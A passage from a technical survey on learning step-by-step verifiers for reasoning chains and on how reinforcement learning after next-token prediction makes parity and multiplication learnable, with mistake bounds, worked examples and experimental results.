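An appendix to *Verify to Amplify* also distinguishes accepting a faulty chain from rejecting it at the wrong step. Suppose the only correct chain is an unknown string of 100 bits. If the learner only has to accept or reject whole chains, it can reject everything until its first mistake, which reveals the correct string. If it also has to locate the first fault, the adversary can force 50 location mistakes. In round t, the adversary puts the fault at step 2t − 1 or 2t, whichever the learner did not name.

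### What the guarantees require

The expert has to find the first fault in every chain, or confirm that there is none. The expert could label chains in advance and present them one by one, but those chains would not include a generator's responses to the verifier being trained. The bounds also don't specify when the mistakes occur. A learner that has made five of its 19 possible mistakes could give a million correct verdicts before the sixth, so the guarantee applies only as long as the expert keeps checking. Using the verifier to improve a generator after training therefore requires a further argument.

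The expert must also always agree with some verifier in H, because a single error can make the learner discard h*, as it can with a fixed sample. Zhang and Chaudhuri studied such errors for learners that can abstain. They found a finite class in which up to l contradictory labels force any learner that abstains only finitely often to make at least l wrong predictions. *Verify to Amplify* leaves the corresponding problem for verifiers open.

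The theorem that no learner can do better than the dimension covers only deterministic learners. The same restriction applies to the classical Littlestone bound, and *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) introduced a separate dimension for learners that make random predictions. *Verify to Amplify* does not define a randomised version of its dimension. Randomness cannot help a learner that must never make a soundness mistake, since that learner must still reject every step that h* might reject. It could help when some soundness mistakes are allowed.

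Even if all these conditions hold, the optimal learner may be too slow to run. Whenever the verifiers in V disagree about a step, it must compute the dimension of two sets of verifiers, and there is no known efficient way to do this for general classes. For large budgets, this dimension equals the Littlestone dimension, so any method that works for all budgets must also compute the Littlestone dimension. Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017), in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension*, proved that even approximating it closely takes more than polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of a complete table of every function's labels. Their proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas. Manurangsi (2022), in *Improved Inapproximability of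 VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique*, strengthened the result by linking it to the search for large, fully connected groups in a network.

Majority vote avoids this calculation, but it still has to count the vote of every remaining verifier, which is impractical for a class such as the 2^120 sets of moves. Some classes have much faster learners. The learner for the river-crossing puzzle only has to look up moves in a list, and Sayedi and colleagues gave polynomial-time methods for two classes in the setting with "I don't know" answers, including linear separators with a margin. *Verify to Amplify* leaves open which other natural classes of verifiers have efficient learners, perhaps ones that make a few more mistakes.

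## Using a learned verifier to strengthen a weak generator

A generator that often makes mistakes can still produce correct chains if a verifier catches each mistake before the next step. *Verify to Amplify* calls a generator α-good for a problem if, after any correct partial chain it produces, its next step is correct with probability at least α.

Without a verifier, an α-good generator may complete a correct chain of T steps with probability only α^T. With α = 0.5 and T = 20, that is about one in a million.

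Now suppose a perfect verifier checks each step immediately, and the generator tries again after every rejection. The probability that n tries at one step all fail is at most (1 − α)^n ≤ e^(−αn). With n = (1/α)·log(T/δ) tries, this probability is at most δ/T. By the union bound, the generator finds a correct step at all T positions with probability at least 1 − δ. With α = 0.5, T = 20 and δ = 1%, 16 tries per step are enough. The whole chain takes at most 320 tries, and about 40 on average.

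The same method can combine several generators. A problem might require calculus, then induction, then a geometric argument, and a different generator might be good at each. At every step, only one of the N generators has to be correct with probability at least α. In each round, all N generators propose a step, and the system keeps the first one the verifier accepts. The limit on rounds per step becomes (1/α)·log(NT/δ), which is 18 for three generators in the same example.

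### Training the verifier together with the generator

A learned verifier makes mistakes, and these affect what the generator writes next. *Verify to Amplify* therefore trains the verifier while it checks the generators' output, using an online learner that makes at most M_s soundness mistakes and at most M_c completeness mistakes (see "Learning a verifier while the generator reacts to it").

1. Draw a first sample of problems. On each one, the generators propose steps and the current verifier accepts or rejects them. If the verifier accepts nothing within the allowed number of rounds, the attempt times out.
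2. An expert labels the proposed steps. After a time-out, the learner updates the verifier on its first mistake, if it made one. If the attempt produced a complete chain with a faulty step, the learner updates the verifier on that step.
3. Draw a second sample and test every version of the verifier from the first stage on it. Keep a version that rarely makes either kind of mistake.
4. Use this verifier without the expert and without further updates. On a new problem, the system returns a complete chain or, after a time-out, "I don't know".

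If every version of the verifier made mistakes often, their total mistakes on the first sample would very probably exceed the limit M_s or M_c. At least one version is therefore likely to be accurate, and the second sample identifies it. Nick Littlestone used this argument in 1989 for ordinary classification. It extends to generators that react to the verifier because the limits hold for any sequence of steps.

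### Wrong answers and abstentions

With probability at least 1 − δ over the training, the system returns a faulty chain on at most a fraction ε_s of problems, where ε_s is the soundness error. It answers "I don't know" on at most a fraction (1 − g) + ε_c + ε_s + δ, where g is the fraction of problems for which the generators are α-good and ε_c is the completeness error. The system can time out if the verifier rejects correct steps or accepts a faulty one, since there may be no correct way to continue from a faulty step.

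The ratio of ε_s to ε_c equals the ratio of M_s to M_c, so the choice of online learner determines which errors are more common. The earlier example had verifiers for a small group of 100 steps, 30 of them faulty, and a large group of a million steps, one of them faulty. The table shows how many problems the first sample needs for these verifiers when δ = 1%, according to the formula in *Verify to Amplify*.

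| How the learner treats unfamiliar steps | M_s | M_c | ε_s | ε_c | Problems in the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all | 0 | 1,000,069 | 0 | 7% | About 114 million |
| Rejects those in the small group, accepts those in the large group | 1 | 70 | 0.1% | 7% | About 8,000 |
| Accepts all | 31 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | About 248,000 |

If the generators are α-good on 90% of problems, the learner in the middle row gives a system that returns a faulty chain on at most 0.1% of problems and abstains on at most 18.1%.

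The soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts a faulty chain at any point while the system works on a problem. It already includes the effect of retries because the system retries in the same way during training and use. For the same reason, the guarantee applies only to the generators used in training. A new generator may produce faulty steps that were absent from the verifier's training data.

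Training also requires many labels. With one generator, 20 steps and 16 tries per step, the expert may have to label 320 steps per problem, or about 2.6 million for 8,000 problems. As with trustable verifiers, a dataset that lists every correct chain for each problem can replace the expert.

### Why an expert's transcripts can be misleading

A simpler approach would be to record the generator working with a perfect verifier, then train a verifier to imitate the perfect one from the transcripts. This is called behaviour cloning, and *Verify to Amplify* shows that it can lead to a much higher soundness error.

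The proof uses a small group of n steps, a constant fraction of which are faulty, and a very large group with a single hidden faulty step. With m training transcripts, the generator draws a step from the small group with probability n/(8m) and otherwise from the large group. If the verifier ever rejects a correct step, the generator enters a failure mode in which it proposes the hidden faulty step half the time.

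A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so the transcripts never show the failure mode. They probably don't contain the hidden step either, and they leave most of the small group unseen. The learner has to choose how to treat unseen steps:

- If it rejects most unseen steps in the large group, it rejects correct steps all the time.
- If it accepts most unseen steps in both groups, it accepts a faulty step from the small group with probability of order n/m.
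- If it accepts most unseen steps in the large group but rejects most of those in the small group, it wrongly rejects a correct step with probability of order n/m. The generator then often proposes the hidden faulty step, which the verifier is likely to accept.

The VC dimension d of this class is proportional to n. Unless the verifier often rejects correct steps, its soundness error is therefore at least of order d/m.

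With interactive training, the verifier's wrong rejections trigger the failure mode while the expert is still present. The first time the verifier accepts the hidden step, the expert corrects the verifier, which rejects that step from then on. The soundness error falls to about 1/m and the completeness error to about d/m, up to logarithmic factors.

This result describes how errors scale, and the difference may be small in practice. If 30% of the small group is faulty, the proof gives a lower bound of about 0.001·n/m on the soundness error of behaviour cloning. The upper bound for interactive training is at best about 8/m, so the lower bound exceeds it only when the small group has about 8,000 steps or more. The construction is also contrived, because it builds the generator's failure mode around the one step that the verifier could not have learned about.

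### When imitation works as well as interaction

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They studied learners that imitate an expert's actions over T steps. According to the older theory, one mistake could take the learner into unfamiliar situations where it makes many more, so the total loss could grow with T².

They proved that the loss need not depend on T if the learner trains by maximising the log-probability of the expert's actions, as in next-token prediction. Suppose the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class Π of policies, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner trained on m recorded runs has an expected reward at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/m below the expert's. With a million policies, R = 1, δ = 1% and 10,000 runs, the difference is at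 most about 1.5%, however long the runs are.

The proof considers whole runs. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, both face the same situations, so the probability that they ever disagree during a run is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, however many mistakes follow.

Foster and colleagues also proved that interaction cannot improve on this in general. With a reward at every step, R can be as large as T, and there is a class of two policies for which any learner, interactive or not, loses reward of order T/m. Interaction can still help if the policy has separate parameters for each step, which a language model does not.

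Both results hold because they measure different errors. In the construction with the hidden step, behaviour cloning and interactive training both disagree with the expert on a fraction of problems of order d/m. The bound of Foster and colleagues treats all such disagreements alike, but *Verify to Amplify* distinguishes between them. After interactive training, nearly all are wrong rejections, while after behaviour cloning a substantial share lead to an accepted faulty step. Interaction therefore helps little if a wrong answer is no worse than "I don't know", but it can help a lot if a wrong answer is much worse.

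### Valid steps that lead nowhere

The definition of an α-good generator implies that every correct partial chain it produces can be extended to a complete solution. Checking that each step is valid doesn't guarantee this. In the river-crossing puzzle, the farmer can take the chicken across and then bring it straight back. Both moves are legal, but the shortest solution takes seven crossings, so a chain limited to seven can't reach a solution after this detour. A verifier that checks only legality would accept both moves, and the system would later time out.

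*Verify to Amplify* acknowledges that its assumption is most relevant when the expert checks for progress as well as validity, as in grading homework. But judging progress can be much harder than judging validity, as the Unique-SAT example showed.

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes progress in its definition of a verifier, which accepts a partial string if some continuation satisfies the required constraint. In one example, the generator writes random bits and the goal is a string of T zeros. Generating whole strings until one is right takes T·2^T calls to the generator on average, while checking each bit as it is generated takes 2T. For T = 20, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

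Another of their examples shows that it is not enough for a continuation to exist, because the generator must also be able to write it. The goal is a string of T bits with even parity. The generator writes T − 1 random bits, then a last bit that makes the parity odd, unless the first T − 1 bits match one secret string, in which case it makes the parity even. Finding an even string that this generator can produce takes on the order of 2^(T−1) calls. The verifier doesn't help, because every partial string has some continuation with even parity. The generator is not α-good, since after almost every string of T − 1 bits it has no chance of writing the right last bit.

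### Small errors in scores

Many learned verifiers give a partial chain a score instead of a yes or no. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies scores that estimate how likely the base model is to complete the chain successfully. Suppose these scores were exact, and each next token were chosen with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the score of the extended chain. The generated chains would then follow the base model's distribution, restricted to successful chains.

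Small verifier errors can accumulate over many steps. Suppose the base model writes a, b and c with equal probability, and a chain succeeds if it contains no c. The successful chains should then contain about as many a's as b's. If the verifier overrates every partial chain that ends in a by 10%, the procedure writes a with probability 52.4% at each step. Over 10,000 steps, this gives about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, a difference of nearly five standard deviations. For small errors, the distance from the correct distribution after T steps grows like the error size times √T. Every chain in this example still succeeds, so the errors harm the variety of the output but not its correctness.

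A delayed score can also reduce the reward. In another example, the reward increases with the number of ones, and the ideal procedure writes a 1 with probability 73%. If each score leaves out the latest token, it shows whether a token was a good choice one step too late to guide that choice, so the procedure writes a 1 only half of the time.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let their algorithm, VGB, delete tokens as it moves at random between partial chains. It adds a token with weight equal to the base model's probability times the score of the longer chain, or deletes the last token with weight equal to the score of the current chain. If a partial chain's score is too high, the algorithm reaches that chain more often but also deletes its last token more often, and the two effects balance. If an exact check is available for complete chains, the complete chains it produces follow the correct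 distribution as closely as desired, despite errors in the intermediate scores.

If every score is within a constant factor of the truth, one run of VGB takes on the order of T² moves, up to logarithmic factors. The run may end on an incomplete chain, so getting a complete one can take about T runs, or T³ moves in total. A small change to VGB reduces the total to T², which is still more than the T steps needed by a procedure that never deletes. If the scores are accurate only on average, the bound on the number of moves rises to order T⁵, and the guarantee is weaker.

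Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB with trained scores. When a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths more closely than the procedure without deletion did (an error of 69.8 versus 92.2). The two methods produced about equally varied tests. On a task built around parity, where accurate scores arrived late, VGB found successful chains faster.

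### How far to go back

Botta and colleagues found that deleting a single token is often not enough to prevent another mistake. They trained a transformer to complete sequences of brackets and collected partial sequences that it had continued with a mistake. When the model restarted from these partial sequences, it completed 33% of them correctly. Deleting one token first raised this to 37%, and deleting eight raised it to 79%. The model had apparently reached an unfamiliar situation several tokens before its first mistake.

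They then trained a very simple verifier on 792 sequences and let it trigger up to four deletions of four tokens each. On 10,000 new and unusual prompts, this reduced errors from 240 to 179. When the language model CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function, a similar verifier raised the share that were distinct and correct from 66.0% to 71.4%. A verifier that gave random scores raised it to 66.3%.

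Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, propose that the model itself should learn how far to go back. Their "Diligent Learner" follows one line of reasoning until it reaches an answer or gives up, and then either stops or returns to an earlier step. They define a partial chain as correct if it can still lead to a solution within the maximum length. They make three assumptions:

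- After a correct partial chain, the model writes a correct next step with probability at least α.
- After a failed attempt, the model can learn to return to the last point from which a solution was still possible.
- A reliable validator can check complete chains.

With up to log(T/δ)/α attempts at each step, the search then succeeds with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For α = 0.5, T = 20 and δ = 1%, the probability of success is at least 96%, with at most 285 returns to earlier steps. The basic theorem requires that the model return to the wrong point no more than about once in 8,000 times. Going back too far discards correct steps. Going back too little is less harmful, because the model can give up again later.

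Training needs only problems with correct chains and works backwards from the end. The model first learns to write the last step given all the earlier ones. Its failed attempts become examples of when to go back. Training then moves to the second-to-last step and continues towards the start, so the model explores each step only after it has learned to complete the rest of the chain.

One example in the paper is a shortest-path problem with two possible starting points. The right choice depends on a parity that gradient descent cannot learn in reasonable time, but the rest of the path is easy to follow, and its end shows whether the choice was right. A model trained only on correct paths succeeds about half the time. If the problem contains 20 such graphs in a row, the model's success rate drops to about one in a million. A model that can return to the start of the current graph needs about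 two attempts per graph.

The assumption about going back is easy to satisfy in this example because the model only has to return to the start of a graph. In a failed proof, finding the last useful step may be almost as hard as finding a proof. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) turns the Diligent Learner into a training framework for language models and measures how often they return to a point from which they can still succeed. A model can also abandon a line of reasoning that would have worked. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) points out that such errors compound over a long search. If a search has a 1% chance of discarding the right branch at each of 20 steps and never returns to it, it keeps that branch only 82% of the time.

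The theory also assumes that α doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer. *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured the probability of a correct next step on logic problems that get harder with every step. For small language models, this probability fell faster than linearly with depth, while the strongest models were partly robust. A moderate decline only makes the search slower. For a chain of 20 steps with δ = 1%, a step with α = 5% needs 152 tries, compared with 16 at α = 50%. But if α started at 50% and halved at every step, the last step alone would need about eight million tries.

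## How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction makes parity learnable

Reinforcement learning changes the generator, whereas a step-by-step verifier can improve a system's answers without changing it. Tsilivis and colleagues study reinforcement learning on a parity task simple enough that a short formula gives the effect of each training round.

Each problem is a string of T random bits, and the answer is their parity. A share p of the training texts are long and give the running parity after every bit. The rest are short and give only the answer. For the bits 1 0 1 1 0, a long text continues with 1 1 0 1 1 and a short text with just 1. Both then finish with an end token. Whether a text is long or short is random and does not depend on the problem, so the model cannot predict it.

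The mixture is a simple model of internet text, where full worked solutions to a hard task may exist but are rare. All the texts are correct, so the only difficulty is that most skip the steps.

### Why one jump is hard and many small steps are easy

A person who knows 49 of 50 random bits still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity of all 50. No smaller group of bits helps either, so a learner cannot start with a rough rule and refine it.

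This is a particular problem for gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter according to an average over examples. The average depends on the target only through the target's correlation with a function the network computes. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. If a function takes values between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all 2^T parity functions therefore add up to at most 1. With 50 bits, the average squared correlation is below 10^(−15). An average over m random examples has a squared error of about 1/m, so the sampling error exceeds the typical correlation until m is around 10^15.

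*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes an earlier proof that the gradient is essentially the same whichever parity function is the target. Such proofs show that some parity function must be hard for any given algorithm, but not which one, so the parity of all the bits could still have been easy. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) ruled this out for networks with one hidden layer. They proved that a slightly noisy form of gradient descent learns nothing useful about any fixed parity function above a minimal size.

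No such proof exists for the transformers that Tsilivis and colleagues train. The difficulty also depends on how the model is trained, since *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* shows that gradient descent with small batches and a specially designed starting point can learn parities in polynomial time.

The long texts avoid the problem. Each new token is the parity of two bits, the previous token and the next input bit. For each position, the learner only has to find which input bit to combine with the previous token, and the right choice predicts the new token perfectly.

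### What next-token prediction learns

During pre-training, the model learns the long texts quickly and makes no progress on the short ones. It also learns how common each kind is, because the loss for next-token prediction is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. When sampled, it therefore writes a long, correct chain with probability p. Otherwise it writes a single random bit, which is right half of the time. Its accuracy is

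p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2.

With p = 0.25, this is 62.5%. Tsilivis and colleagues found that transformers matched this formula at the end of pre-training for the small values of p they tested.

Greedy decoding behaves differently because it always takes the most probable token. In a set of 800 problems with p = 0.25, for example, 200 have long texts and 600 have short ones.

1. All 200 long texts begin with a copy of the first input bit. The short texts begin with the parity, which happens to equal the first bit in about 300 cases. The first bit is therefore the most probable first token, with probability 500/800, or (1 + p)/2 in general.
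2. Of the 500 texts that begin this way, 300 now end and 200 continue. The model stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p) and continues with probability 2p/(1 + p).
3. Greedy decoding stops if 1 − p is greater than 2p, which means p < 1/3.

Below this threshold, the model copies the first bit and stops, so its answer is right half the time. Above it, the model writes the whole chain and is always right. In experiments with 25 bits, the accuracy of greedy decoding changed at about p = 1/3, as the calculation predicts.

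### Rewarding successes doubles the odds of a long chain

Suppose the model answers 800 new problems, and training keeps only the correct responses. With p = 0.25, about 200 responses are long and correct. About 600 are guesses, and 300 of these are correct. Long chains therefore make up 200 of the 500 correct responses, or 40%, up from 25% of all responses. If the model then trains on the correct responses by next-token prediction, as in STaR, it learns to write long chains 40% of the time. This is above one third, so one round is enough to make greedy decoding correct.

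In general, one round changes the share of long chains from p to

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

The odds of a long chain, p/(1 − p), double each round because every long chain passes the filter but only half of the guesses do. After n rounds, the share of long chains is 2ⁿp/(2ⁿp + 1 − p). The table shows this for 50 bits and p = 0.05.

| Rounds | Share of long chains | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding | Average length in tokens |
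|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 52.5% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 54.8% | 50% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 58.7% | 50% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.296 | 64.8% | 50% | 15.5 |
| 4 | 0.457 | 72.9% | 100% | 23.4 |

The model changes gradually, as the sampling column shows, but with greedy decoding it appears to learn nothing for three rounds and then master the task in the fourth.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If one text in a million were long, 19 rounds would be enough. But the model would at first need about a million attempts to produce one long chain, so the number of samples grows much faster than the number of rounds.

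The same calculation works for other tasks. If long responses succeed with probability a and short ones with probability b, keeping only the successful responses multiplies the odds of a long response by a/b. For parity this ratio is 1/0.5 = 2.

### The two theorems

Tsilivis and colleagues prove these results for a model much simpler than a transformer. The model has a separate linear predictor for each output position, as in Malach's work, plus an extra one that decides whether to stop after the first token. From the second position on, the predictors also receive the product of the latest token and each input bit. When bits are written as +1 and −1, the product of two bits is their parity, so a linear predictor can compute each step of the chain.

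The theorem on pre-training assumes that p is between 0 and 3/4 and that training uses stochastic gradient descent with a regularisation term that keeps the weights small. For a small enough error ε, a number of steps polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/p is enough. With high probability, the trained model then has these properties on every problem:

- It writes the long, correct chain with probability p, up to an error of order ε.
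- It writes the short, correct answer with probability (1 − p)/2, up to an error of order ε.
- With greedy decoding, it copies the first bit and stops if p < 1/3, and writes the full correct chain if p > 1/3.

ε must shrink as p approaches 1/3, because the model has to estimate two nearly equal probabilities accurately enough to tell which is larger. Tsilivis and colleagues use this to explain why transformers were hard to train near the threshold.

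The theorem on reinforcement learning applies STaR to such a model with p < 1/3. After O(log((1 − p)/p)) rounds, each with polynomially many steps, greedy decoding produces the full correct chain on every problem. If p shrinks no faster than some power of 1/T, the total number of steps is polynomial in T.

In this theorem, a long response earns the reward only if every token is right, while a short response earns it if the answer is right. A short response that guesses correctly is therefore still rewarded, which is why the odds double instead of reaching certainty at once.

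The proof treats each round of STaR as a new round of pre-training. The successful responses have the same form as the original mixture but with a larger share of long chains, so the first theorem applies again. Errors in this share can roughly double each round, so an error of ε per round can grow to about 15ε over four rounds. The pre-training error must therefore be small compared with p/(1 − p), or the accumulated errors could hide the growth of the long chains.

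The linear model limits what the theorems show. Its first predictor cannot represent the parity of all the bits, so it would fail to learn the short texts with any amount of data, whereas a transformer can represent this parity but fails for lack of samples. Tsilivis and colleagues partly address this difference by proving that the first token has the same probabilities for any logistic regression that can use every parity function except the full one. The threshold of 1/3 therefore holds without linearity, but it still depends on the claim that a transformer cannot find the full parity in reasonable time.

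The bounds on the number of steps are also very loose. One grows like T⁹/ε⁶, and T⁹ alone is about 2 × 10^15 for 50 bits. In the experiments, pre-training on about five million sequences was enough to prepare a transformer for reinforcement learning.

### Experiments with 50 bits

In the main experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on 50-bit problems with p = 0.25. Greedy accuracy was still about 50% after more than ten million sequences of next-token prediction. When they switched after 20,000 training steps to GRPO with an outcome reward, accuracy quickly rose to 100%, and the greedy response grew from 1 token to 50. Each GRPO update used 64 sequences, compared with 256 in a pre-training step, and the GRPO phase as a whole used a tiny fraction of the data.

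REINFORCE and STaR gave similar results, except that training was unstable when STaR used an outcome reward and a high sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute the instability to scarce rewards and the lack of any penalty for failures. The theorem covers only STaR with the stricter reward.

Reinforcement learning could also start too early. From some early checkpoints, responses became longer but accuracy stayed low. The formula with a and b may explain why. If the model's long chains were right 60% of the time and its guesses 50%, the odds of a long chain would still grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, but accuracy could not rise above 60% unless the model also learned the steps.

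Rarer chains require more pre-training. With p = 0.1, all three algorithms succeeded at most temperatures after 20,000 steps. With p = 0.05, none did so reliably, but they succeeded more often after 50,000 steps.

On short problems, next-token prediction sometimes succeeds by itself. With 11 or 12 bits, some transformers eventually learned to give the parity in a single token, without a chain. With 12 bits, this happened in only one of three runs of up to 100,000 steps, or about 26 million sequences. From 6 to 12 bits, the gap between the number of samples needed with and without reinforcement learning appeared to grow exponentially. This is a small range from which to infer a growth rate, but exponential growth fits the theory of parity.

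### Skipped steps and wrong steps

Real worked solutions often leave out steps, so Tsilivis and colleagues added a third kind of text that omits every other running parity. Each of its tokens after the first usually depends on three bits instead of two, which makes it harder to learn than the full chain but much easier than text that gives only the final parity.

With 15-bit inputs and 10% of each kind of chain in the training data, the models learned the full chains first and the medium ones later. A model that switched to reinforcement learning after 5,000 steps ended up writing almost only full chains, while one that switched after 50,000 steps used both kinds. Adding a length penalty made the second model accurate and brief, but the same penalty made training fail from the 5,000-step checkpoint, because that model had not yet learned the medium chains.

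Medium chains can also make reinforcement learning unnecessary. With 10% full and 35% medium chains, next-token prediction alone produced correct greedy answers, even though the share of full chains was far below one third.

Another variation adds errors to the training texts. If only the final token can be wrong, with probability η, sampled accuracy falls to (1 + (1 − 2η)p)/2, but the greedy threshold stays the same. With p = 0.25 and η = 10%, accuracy is 60% instead of 62.5%. If every step can be wrong and later steps build on the error, accuracy falls much further. For 50 bits and 10% noise, the final token of a long chain is right almost exactly half the time.

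The model then seemed to learn nothing about the answer during pre-training, yet reinforcement learning still succeeded with some combinations of algorithm and temperature. Tsilivis and colleagues leave the explanation open. The model may have learned each step, since the correct token was still the most probable, and a lower temperature or the reward may have removed the random errors.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

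Multiplying large numbers is a harder test than parity because it involves many operations that depend on one another. Tsilivis and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 808,000 multiplication examples. A fraction p of the examples included every line of the long multiplication, and the rest gave only the result.

With a small p, greedy accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pre-training. In some runs, sampled accuracy jumped to about p, as the theory predicts when guesses almost never succeed. The threshold for greedy decoding was near 1/2 instead of 1/3 because short texts begin with an answer marker. The first token therefore already separates short texts from long ones, and greedy decoding picks the more common kind.

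For multiplying two five-digit numbers with p = 0.25, GRPO with an outcome reward then raised greedy accuracy from about 0% to 100%. Guessing a ten-digit product succeeds about once in ten billion attempts, so nearly every correct answer comes from a long chain. In the idealised calculation, one round of filtering is therefore enough, whereas parity with a small p needs several.

The method failed on seven-digit numbers with p = 0.1. None of the three models learned the long chains, even after 38 hours of pre-training on a GPU, so reinforcement learning had no long chains to amplify. The theory is based on how often good chains appear in the data, but the model must also have learned to write them.

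Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's 3-billion-parameter language model, on half of the training problems in GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. They kept the worked solution in only 5% of the examples. They then trained the model with GRPO on the other half. The reward was 100 points for a correct answer in the right place and fewer points for following the format.

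At the start of this phase, the model mostly wrote placeholder text instead of reasoning and then guessed the answer. As training continued, it wrote worked solutions more often. It soon matched the accuracy of the best model fine-tuned with all the worked solutions, even when GRPO began after a single pass through the fine-tuning data.

Accuracy then rose above this level, and the responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning examples. The text Llama was trained on before the experiment probably included other worked solutions. In a control experiment with no worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, two checkpoints still learned to solve the problems, and their responses did not get longer. The GSM8K results therefore fit the reweighting mechanism in the early phase, but p does not measure all the good chains available to the model. Experiments on MATH, a set of harder competition problems,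 have the same difficulty because Meta had probably trained the models heavily on it.

### Why responses grow longer, and when they shrink

Reasoning models often write longer responses as reinforcement learning proceeds. Tsilivis and colleagues argue that this happens because the model has learned to succeed with long responses and not with short ones. A more common explanation is that hard problems need more computation than a network can do in one step, but a small transformer could represent parity without a chain.

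By the same reasoning, responses should shrink if short ones succeed more often. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that one vision-language model's responses grew longer when it trained on two datasets together, but became much shorter when it trained on only one of them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that the median response of two other models became shorter during training. Many of their early responses were long and repetitive, and some reached the length limit before giving an answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that an initial negative correlation between length and reward can push a model towards shorter chains.

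A long response can also be a sign that the model is having difficulty. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses to each problem and found that the shorter ones were typically more likely to be correct, possibly because a model that starts badly keeps writing but rarely recovers. In the parity task, by contrast, the model picks the long format at random, and the format causes the success.

Reweighting within each problem cannot explain all growth in length. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses grew longer even on problems that a model already solved on every attempt, where GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero. This suggests that habits learned on harder problems carry over to easy ones, plausibly because the same parameters produce both. Losses such as GRPO's also have a built-in preference about length, whatever the rewards, as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*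 points out.

### Paying during training or at every question

The pre-trained model fails on parity partly because of greedy decoding. The model already writes correct chains with probability p, so a user could draw many samples and take a majority vote. The following calculation uses the paper's formulas but is not in the paper.

Each sample is right with probability 1/2 + p/2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of n independent samples is wrong with probability at most e^(−np²/2), so the number of samples needed is of order 1/p². For an error of at most 1%, 148 samples are enough if p = 0.25, and about 3,700 if p = 0.05. With 50 bits and p = 0.05, those samples take about 12,700 tokens per problem, whereas the model writes 50 tokens after reinforcement learning.

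Part of the gain from reinforcement learning thus comes from moving sampling from use to training. If four rounds of STaR with 3,200 samples each were enough, as the idealised formula suggests for p = 0.05, training would use fewer samples than voting on four problems. This comparison leaves out the computation needed for parameter updates, but the advantage would still grow with every further problem.

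A user who knows that long responses are better can use methods that need even less computation. Taking the longest of 90 samples gives a 99% chance of a correct chain at p = 0.05. Forbidding the model to stop after the first token would immediately make greedy decoding write the whole chain. Reinforcement learning does not require this knowledge, because it learns from the rewards which kind of response works. But in this task it does not discover a method that the pre-trained model lacked.

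### Where the good chains come from

The main assumption is that the training data already contains correct chains. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this more natural than the older assumption that every example has a perfect chain, but it is still a strong requirement for problems that nobody has solved in writing. If p is exponentially small in T, the number of rounds stays moderate, but the model needs exponentially many attempts to find its first long chain.

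Later experiments also suggest that exposure to reasoning before reinforcement learning matters. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards or substitutes for a true reward. Some models failed to generalise under these conditions. Fine-tuning them on reasoning chains beforehand helped, and combining this with further pre-training restored their ability to generalise. Further pre-training followed by fine-tuning without chains did not restore it.

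*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) replaces rare example chains with step rewards. Its one-layer transformer must learn the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. The transformer combines the relevant bits in pairs, then pairs the results, and so on. A fixed restriction on which tokens each step can use stands in for pre-training.

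The reward for each step compares it with the correct result given the model's own previous step, even if that step was wrong. Every step receives useful feedback from the start, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the model can learn the whole chain in a single gradient update. Supervised training on the model's own chains takes one update per level (four for 16 relevant bits) when it compares each step with a fixed reference, because feedback on later steps is useful only once the earlier ones are right. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter, so parity is as hard to learn as it was originally.

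## When rewarding only the final answer teaches the right steps

An outcome reward credits every step of a successful chain equally, including useless steps and mistakes that later steps cancel. Training can still find the right steps if they appear more often in successful chains than in failed ones. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) work out when this happens in a simplified model of training.

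### The task-advantage ratio

In this theoretical setup, pre-training has already given the language model a finite set of skills, called tasks. Each skill maps the text so far to one candidate next token. At each of the T steps in a chain, the model picks a skill at random. Training changes the probability of picking each skill but not the skills themselves.

The same sequence of skills, called the target composition, solves every problem, but the learner doesn't know which sequence it is. A verifier accepts or rejects each finished chain as a whole. As in STaR, the learner makes the accepted chains more probable and ignores the rest.

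The task-advantage ratio R of a skill at a given step is

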